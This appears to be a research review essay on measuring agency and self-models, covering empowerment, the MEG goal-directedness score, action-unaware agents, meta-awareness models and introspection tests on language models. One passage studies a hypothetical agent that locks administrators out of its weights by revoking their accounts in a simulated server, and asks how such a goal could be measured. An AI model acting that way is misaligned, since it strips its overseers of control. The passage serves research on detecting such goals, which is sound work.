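| Point in the task | What the agent's actions can bring about | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
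| Start | An even chance of cheese or shock, or a look at the cue | 1 bit |
| Trapped in an arm | The same observation again | 0 bits |
| After seeing the cue | Cheese, shock or the cue again | 1.585 bits |

At the start, the left and right arms count as one action because the agent expects the same thing from both. After the cue it can tell them apart, so it has three distinct options.

Wilson and colleagues describe the three values as intermediate, low and high "phenotypes" of agency. They set one agent's beliefs by hand to match a small maze and calculated its empowerment at different points, rather than measuring three kinds of trained system. By this measure, the same agent goes from intermediate to high agency when it reads a sign.

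The ranking also depends on the version of empowerment. The table gives "potential" empowerment, which assumes that the agent is free to take any action. Wilson and colleagues also describe "actual" empowerment, which takes the agent's preferences into account. An agent that likes cheese always visits the cue and then fetches the cheese, so its actual empowerment is always zero. Wilson and colleagues choose the potential version because it suits their general hypothesis that exploring increases empowerment.

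The maze supports that hypothesis partly because of how its hidden states are defined. An agent that enters the left arm and gets a shock learns that the cheese was on the right, just as it would have from the cue, but it ends up with no empowerment. The model counts this as no information gain because its hidden states leave out anything that can't affect later observations.

Small changes in what the agent observes can also change its empowerment. In the standard T-maze from pymdp, a software library for active inference, the agent also observes its own position. Wilson and colleagues report that every action then has a distinct result, so empowerment is at its maximum from the first step and the difference between "intermediate" and "high" empowerment disappears. A lamp in the trap that lit up in a different colour for each of the three actions would raise empowerment there from 0 to 1.585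 bits, although the agent would still be stuck. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about. That would exclude the lamp, but an observer would first have to know the agent's preferences.

### Do the levels show which controls will work?

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the governance of AI "must shift from external control to internal modulation" as agents' empowerment rises. In their view, agents with no empowerment respond only to physical constraints, and those with intermediate empowerment respond to direct external controls and to changes in their preferences. Agents with high empowerment require controls that work through their own model of the world, such as social norms or changed preferences.

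They didn't test any controls, and their own maze suggests a counterexample. Suppose that after the agent has seen the cue, someone locks the arm containing the cheese, so that choosing this arm leaves the agent where it is. The agent can now bring about only two results, so its empowerment falls from 1.585 bits to 1. The lock works on this "high-agency" agent by taking away an option. If an agent's category changes with each step or locked door, the category is also a poor basis for deciding how to govern it.

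It is plausible that an agent with more options is more likely to find a way around any one barrier. To test this, researchers could give the same task to agents with different levels of empowerment, use barriers to control some and altered preferences to control others, and record how often each control held. Altering preferences is easy in an active-inference agent because it has a preference table that someone can edit, but a language model has no such table.

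### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

Empowerment measures what an agent could do and ignores what it is trying to do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure the second. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Their maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the improvement in prediction over random guessing that comes from assuming a goal. For a single choice among n actions,

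MEG = max over β of E[ ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n) ]

E is the average over the system's actual choices, and π_β is the softmax rule with precision β applied to the actions' expected utilities.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let the utility be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is 0.69, which gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options. Doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves MEG at 0.19. MEG therefore does not require separating γ from the preference gap, because it depends only on their product.

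MEG can be high when empowerment is low for the same agent, or the reverse. The next table gives both measures, in bits, for agents in the T-maze that have seen the cue and for one in the trap. For MEG, the assumed goal is to reach the cheese and avoid the shock.

| Agent | Potential empowerment | Actual empowerment | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Chooses at random | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 |
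| Always goes to the shock | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Trapped in an arm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows that reliably avoiding a goal counts as much as reliably pursuing it, since neither is likely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this peculiarity.

In tests in a small grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, MEG fell towards zero as the agent's actions were made more random. Enlarging the goal area from one square to as many as four lowered MEG for the true goal, because success became easier and was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that goal. The score stayed high when the test searched over many possible goals, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the true one.

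That search has to be limited to certain kinds of goal. If the possible goals include "take exactly these actions", every deterministic system gets the maximum score, for the same reason that every behaviour is optimal for some goal. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about chosen outcomes in the world. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore not be very insightful. Their method also needs an environment where researchers can try out other behaviours, and it may take too much computation for large problems.

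Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measures such as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) cannot be objective. Some of their examples don't seem to count against MEG. If there is no cheese in the maze, an observer can't distinguish a mouse looking for it from one wandering at random, but MEG is then zero, which correctly reflects the lack of evidence. Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is stronger. If the cheese is always in a lit corner, "get the cheese" and "reach the lit corner" predict the mouse's behavior equally well. They also show that the calculation becomes intractable when several agents respond to one another, as two mice competing for the same cheese would.

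A low score can also come from lack of ability. One mouse might miss the cheese a fifth of the time because it has a poor sense of smell, and another because it doesn't much want the cheese. An observer who records only where the cheese is and where the mouse goes would give both mice a score of 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from Everitt and others that first estimates what a system can do in controlled tests, then compares its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow. By that standard, the mouse with the poor sense of smell would be fully goal-directed.

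Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a language model that might try to block administrators' access to its weights, but only as a thought experiment. Researchers could measure this in a simulated server. Suppose an agent revokes an administrator's account in 90 of 100 runs, and the account is obsolete in all of them. The goals "lock out administrators" and "remove obsolete accounts" both get a MEG of 0.37 nats, so these runs can't distinguish between them. The researchers could then add 100 runs in which the account is in use. If the agent revokes it in only 10 of these, the MEG over all 200 runs falls to zero for locking out administrators but stays at 0.37 nats for removing obsolete accounts.

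## Does the framework yield a measurable self-model?

An observer can know that an agent revokes accounts without knowing whether the agent represents itself as the one revoking them. To represent itself that way, the agent would need a self-model, the part of a generative model that represents the system's own states, actions or beliefs. Researchers use the term for three things that need different measurements. An action model covers the system's body and what the system does with it. A reliability model covers the system's beliefs and how far it should trust them. A self-report is an output, usually a sentence, about the system. The table uses a robot that picks up cups as an example.

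| | What it adds to the generative model | Example | What a researcher can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action model | Hidden states for the body and the action taken | The gripper is 10 cm from the cup and closing | Logged positions and motor commands |
| Reliability model | Hidden states that set how much each piece of evidence counts | The camera misjudges distances when its lens fogs up | The errors the robot really makes |
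| Self-report | Nothing by itself | "I may miss the cup" | The states that the sentence describes |

A self-report is evidence of a reliability model only if it depends on one, because a timer could make the robot print "I may miss the cup" every evening. The robot could also have both models but no way to report anything.

### Inferring one's own actions

An agent that keeps a record of its commands doesn't have to infer them. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) uses the term "strange" for systems without such a record, whose active states affect their internal states only through the senses. An observer who ascribes beliefs to a strange system has to include beliefs about its actions, a, as well as the outside world, s, so q(s) becomes q(s,a). The system therefore looks as if it infers its own actions, and the paper takes this as an elementary form of agency.

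Suppose an agent on a windy ledge has either stepped left or stood still, and assigns each a probability of 0.5. It then senses that it has moved left. A step would move it left with probability 0.9, and if it stood still, the wind would move it left with probability 0.3. The posterior probability that it stepped is therefore 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If a log shows that it did step, the surprise of the true action under this belief is −ln 0.75, or 0.29 nats. The average surprise over many actions measures how good the action model is, and would be zero for an agent with an exact record of its actions.

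As with other beliefs ascribed under the principle, the observer has to look inside the system to find out whether anything there represents the 0.75. The paper's example is a handwriting simulation in which the modellers wrote the agent's beliefs into its equations.

A language model meets the structural condition for strangeness because each token it writes reaches the network only as new input. But the network receives the exact token, so it doesn't have to infer what was written. It may still have to infer who wrote it, because a developer can insert words into the model's side of a conversation. An action model for a language model would therefore have to include a model of who wrote the text.

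### Agents that do not know what they did

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares agents that know their past actions with agents that have to infer them. All the agents begin with a random transition table and learn from experience where each action leads. They can see exactly which tile they are on, and each action always has the same effect.

An action-aware agent compares plans only by their expected free energy, G, because all its plans share the same past. An action-unaware agent treats a plan as a sequence of actions covering the whole episode. It therefore also calculates the free energy of its observations so far under each plan, F(π), and gives the plan a probability proportional to exp(−F(π) − G(π)). For example, two plans might have the same G, but the first begins with a step left and the second with a step right. If the agent finds itself on the left, and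 its table gives that result a probability of 0.9 under the first plan and 0.1 under the second, F is 0.105 for the first plan and 2.303 for the second. The agent then assigns a probability of 0.9 to having followed the first plan.

The researchers trained ten agents of each type in a T-shaped maze and ten of each in a grid of nine tiles.

| | T-maze | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 100 episodes of 4 steps | 180 episodes of 5 steps |
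| Possible plans | 64 | 256 |
| Action-aware agents | All succeed from episode 33, apart from a few lapses | All succeed by episode 37, then results worsen |
| Action-unaware agents | All succeed from episode 36, with a few more mistakes overall | All succeed by episode 38, then results worsen more sharply |

In the grid, the share of successful agents of both types later fell below 50 per cent in some episodes, but it mostly stayed above 60 per cent from about episode 60 onwards. Even late in training, some poor plans became more probable than the best ones. The researchers leave explaining this to future work.

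Not knowing their own actions thus made little difference to the agents' success in these tasks, but it greatly increased the computation required. At the end of an episode in the T-maze, an action-aware agent has to update its beliefs about four moments. An action-unaware agent has to do this for each of 64 plans, for a total of 256 updates. In the grid, the action-aware agent makes 5 updates and the action-unaware agent makes 1,280. The researchers say this computational load currently prevents the agents from scaling to larger simulations.

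In this case, researchers calculated an action model for a system that learned. In the T-maze, the plan with the lowest F was mostly the one the agents were following, and its F rose sharply in episodes when some of them took another route. However, the test was easy because the agents moved only through their own actions, and an outside force such as wind would have made it harder. The final free energy was also slightly lower for the action-aware agents, which had less to infer about themselves, so a low F doesn't indicate an elaborate self-model.

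### Estimating one's own reliability

*Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action* (Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues, 2021) adds levels to the standard agent to model how people notice that their attention has wandered. The lowest level infers what is in the world. The middle level infers whether the agent is focused or distracted, which sets the precision of the lowest level's evidence, or how much that evidence counts. The top level represents meta-awareness, the capacity to notice what one is currently conscious of, and sets the precision of the evidence about attention. The agent can also decide to refocus, which the paper treats as a mental action.

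Suppose that nine tones in ten are low and the rest are high. The agent hears a tone correctly 95 per cent of the time when it is focused and 60 per cent of the time when it is distracted. When it hears a tone as high, it should assign a probability of 0.68 to the tone being high if it assumes that it is focused, but only 0.14 if it assumes that it is distracted.

The agent can also work out which state it is in, because a distracted agent hears too many high tones. If it starts undecided, hearing one high tone in ten raises the probability that it was focused to 0.92, while hearing four lowers it to 0.12. If low meta-awareness cut the weight of this evidence to a fifth, four high tones would lower the probability only to 0.40, and the agent would be slower to notice its lapse.

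To measure such a model, a researcher would compare how reliable the agent takes its hearing to be with how often it hears correctly. Sandved-Smith and his co-authors designed their agent, including its levels, to simulate mind-wandering. *Metacognitive Feelings* describes a similar simulation as a proof of concept that its makers hope to extend to other mental processes.

An agent can estimate precision without modelling itself. If someone plays static over the tones, an agent that distinguishes a quiet room from a noisy one does the same calculations as an agent that tracks its own distraction. The agent models itself only if its estimate tracks changes in its own processing and it can distinguish them from changes in the room. The mental action of refocusing helps it make this distinction, because refocusing would improve a distracted agent's hearing but would not remove the static.

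Trained networks provide a better test. In *Awareness of being*, Idei, Suzuki and Yamashita (2026) trained a recurrent network, which carries its activity over from one step to the next, by lowering a free energy. The data came from 100,000 steps in which a simulated agent wandered at random in a space with food. The network received the agent's position, a cue to the food's location and the agent's energy level. All these signals became noisier when the energy was abnormally low or high, and part of the network predicted the noise. Since this noise depends on the agent's own condition, the prediction is a reasonable candidate for a reliability model. The researchers chose the true noise levels, so anyone with the network could check its predictions against them.

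Their study is mainly about another number, W, which they call a meta-attentional parameter. It multiplies the complexity term in the free energy of past observations, like the weight in the loss of some autoencoders. A larger W keeps the network's beliefs closer to what it already expected, so its observations change them less. By adjusting W, Idei and colleagues could keep the agent's attention on its present bodily state, which they compare to mindfulness. But they set W themselves, so it is a control on the network rather than one of its beliefs.

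In *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering*, a similar network adjusts this weight while it runs. When its average recent error becomes small, the weight tends to switch to a high value, and the network relies more on its own expectations. When the error becomes large, the weight tends to switch back, and the network relies more on observations again. The weight therefore depends on the network's own accuracy. However, the designers supplied the switching rule, and a thermostat responds to temperature in much the same way. To count as a reliability model, the weight would at least have to predict how accurate the network will be in new conditions.

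### Screens within screens

Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues (2024), in *The inner screen model of consciousness*, describe the anatomy of the brain as a set of nested Markov blankets. They call such a boundary a "holographic screen", a term borrowed from physics. For the parts of the brain behind the innermost screen, the rest of the brain is part of the outside world, so one part of the brain models other parts. Ramstead and colleagues hypothesise that consciousness belongs to brains with an innermost blanket that can't be divided further and has active states that regulate activity elsewhere in the brain. *The Awareness-First Theory* describes this regulation as covert action that adjusts precision.

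They also give a simple definition of free energy at a screen, the boundary between two systems. The systems take turns writing strings of bits on it, and each system's free energy is the difference between the string it wrote and the string it reads next. If a system writes 10110010 and reads 10100011, the strings differ in two places. One could calculate this difference for the messages between two programs, but a program that echoed every message would reduce it to zero without either program learning anything about itself.

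A test of the hypothesis would have to find the innermost blanket, whose interior can't be divided further. This is difficult in an artificial network because a single activation can't be divided either, so researchers would first have to choose a smallest scale. They could then alter a candidate's activity to check whether it regulates the rest of the network, as the hypothesis requires. Ramstead and colleagues say that nobody can verify what the internal states represent, because an intact blanket hides them. This may be true of the idealised systems in the theory, but in practice researchers can copy a software network's activations without changing what it does next. Nobody seems to have looked for an innermost blanket in a trained network.

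*A beautiful loop* (2025), by Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria, adds recursion. According to *The Awareness-First Theory*, they propose that awareness arises when a system models and updates its own predictive activity, as well as inferring the causes of what it senses. The system's beliefs then become inputs to the model that produced them. Laukkonen and his co-authors call the recurrent sharing of beliefs throughout the system "epistemic depth". They propose a single "hyper-model" that controls precision at every level, whereas each level of the mind-wandering agent controls precision only for the level below.

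The loop can't contain a complete copy of the system. If a network has 4,096 numbers per token, a separate copy adds another 4,096, which a complete model would also have to copy. The hyper-model must therefore be a summary, such as one estimate of reliability for each level. Researchers could measure its contribution by cutting the feedback from the summary and recording how much worse the system predicts its observations. If a three-level system had an average surprise of 1.2 nats with the summary and 1.5 without it, the loop would reduce surprise by 0.3 nats. They would also need a control that replaced the summary with an equally large input about something else, because extra inputs often improve predictions. No one seems to have made this measurement on a trained system.

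### From self-model to experience

Some of these researchers infer consciousness from the structures they describe, but their own work gives reasons to distinguish the two. In *‘Seeing the Dark’*, Limanowski and Friston (2018) discuss the philosophical theory that the experience of being someone comes from a "transparent" self-model, one that a person uses without noticing that it is a model. They associate this transparency with beliefs about action and link introspective attention to precision. This roughly matches the difference between an action model and a reliability model.

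In a later paper, *Attenuating oneself*, Limanowski and Friston consider people who report experiences without any sense of self. Such people may still plan and control their behaviour, which requires a self-model according to the theory. Limanowski and Friston interpret these reports as rare cases of computational self-modelling without the experience of a self. If that can happen in a person, then even a well-measured self-model in a machine would not establish that the machine experiences being someone.

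*A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)* (2025) models a form of consciousness that people describe as aware of itself but without an ego or a point of view. It gives the agent higher-order beliefs about the parameters of its own generative model. On this account, a system could have something like a reliability model without the sense of being an agent in a particular place. *A beautiful loop* likewise distinguishes epistemic depth from self-consciousness.

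*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) treats recurrent self-modelling as a possible further condition for consciousness that its supporters have to defend separately. The paper again requires a computation to show up in how the system responds to interventions, whatever labels an observer uses. This test is also useful for measuring self-models without making claims about consciousness. A variable labelled "meta-awareness" in a diagram passes only if changing it changes how much weight the system gives its evidence.

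### Networks that predict themselves

The most direct measurements of self-models in trained networks come from outside the free-energy literature. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), Premakumar and colleagues trained networks to predict their own internal activations while also classifying images or text. The training loss was the classification error plus a weighted self-prediction error.

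The networks became simpler. Their weights had a narrower spread, and they had a lower λ, singular learning theory's measure of complexity. The effect grew as the researchers put more emphasis on self-prediction. Premakumar and colleagues conclude that the networks had made themselves easier to predict.

The error of a self-prediction is a poor measure on its own because a network can reduce it by changing its activations without predicting them any better. Suppose an activation is always either 1 or −1 and the network always predicts 0. The squared error is 1. If training halves the activation to 0.5 or −0.5, the error falls to 0.25 even though the prediction is still always 0, and the next layer can compensate by doubling its weights. In the extreme case, a network with constant activations predicts itself perfectly. An agent that stays in a dark room lowers its surprise in the same way,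 so a proponent of the free-energy principle could have expected this result. But the form of the training loss would also lead to that expectation without the principle.

### Can language models report on themselves?

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues asked whether language models know things about themselves that an outsider could not learn from their behaviour. They trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter of the answer. They then trained another model on the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the other model did, even after they deliberately changed its behaviour through further training. They found this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

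This measures an action model, since it compares predicted actions with real ones. However, a model could do well by partly working out the answer and then describing it, without representing itself as the system that would give it. Two identical calculators would also predict each other perfectly without a self-model.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, tested self-reports against internal states that he had put there. He recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activations in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. The advantage of intervening is that a correct answer has to depend on the altered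 activations, because nothing in the conversation mentions the concept.

Naming a concept is a different task from estimating one's own reliability, and a model that misses four injections in five is not a reliable source of information about its own states. Injected patterns are also artificial, so the success rate may not carry over to the states that arise when a model works normally.

In another experiment, on authorship, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. If he had also added the matching concept to the model's activations before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on a record of its earlier internal activity, not only on whether the word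 suited the text. The equivalent in the windy-ledge example would be planting a trace of an intention to step left in an agent that had stood still.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* gives a reason to expect that systems that observe their own actions only indirectly will have beliefs about those actions. But it doesn't predict how often a language model will recognise its own words, or which activations the judgement will depend on. Kulveit's more specific prediction is that models will become more self-aware as the loop between action and perception tightens. Lindsey found that models with only pretraining did poorly at detecting injected concepts and often reported injections that had not happened, whereas some models with later training did better. That fits the prediction, since later training often includes learning from the model's own outputs. But the support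 is weak, because the same training also teaches a model to answer questions about itself and to say no when nothing has happened.
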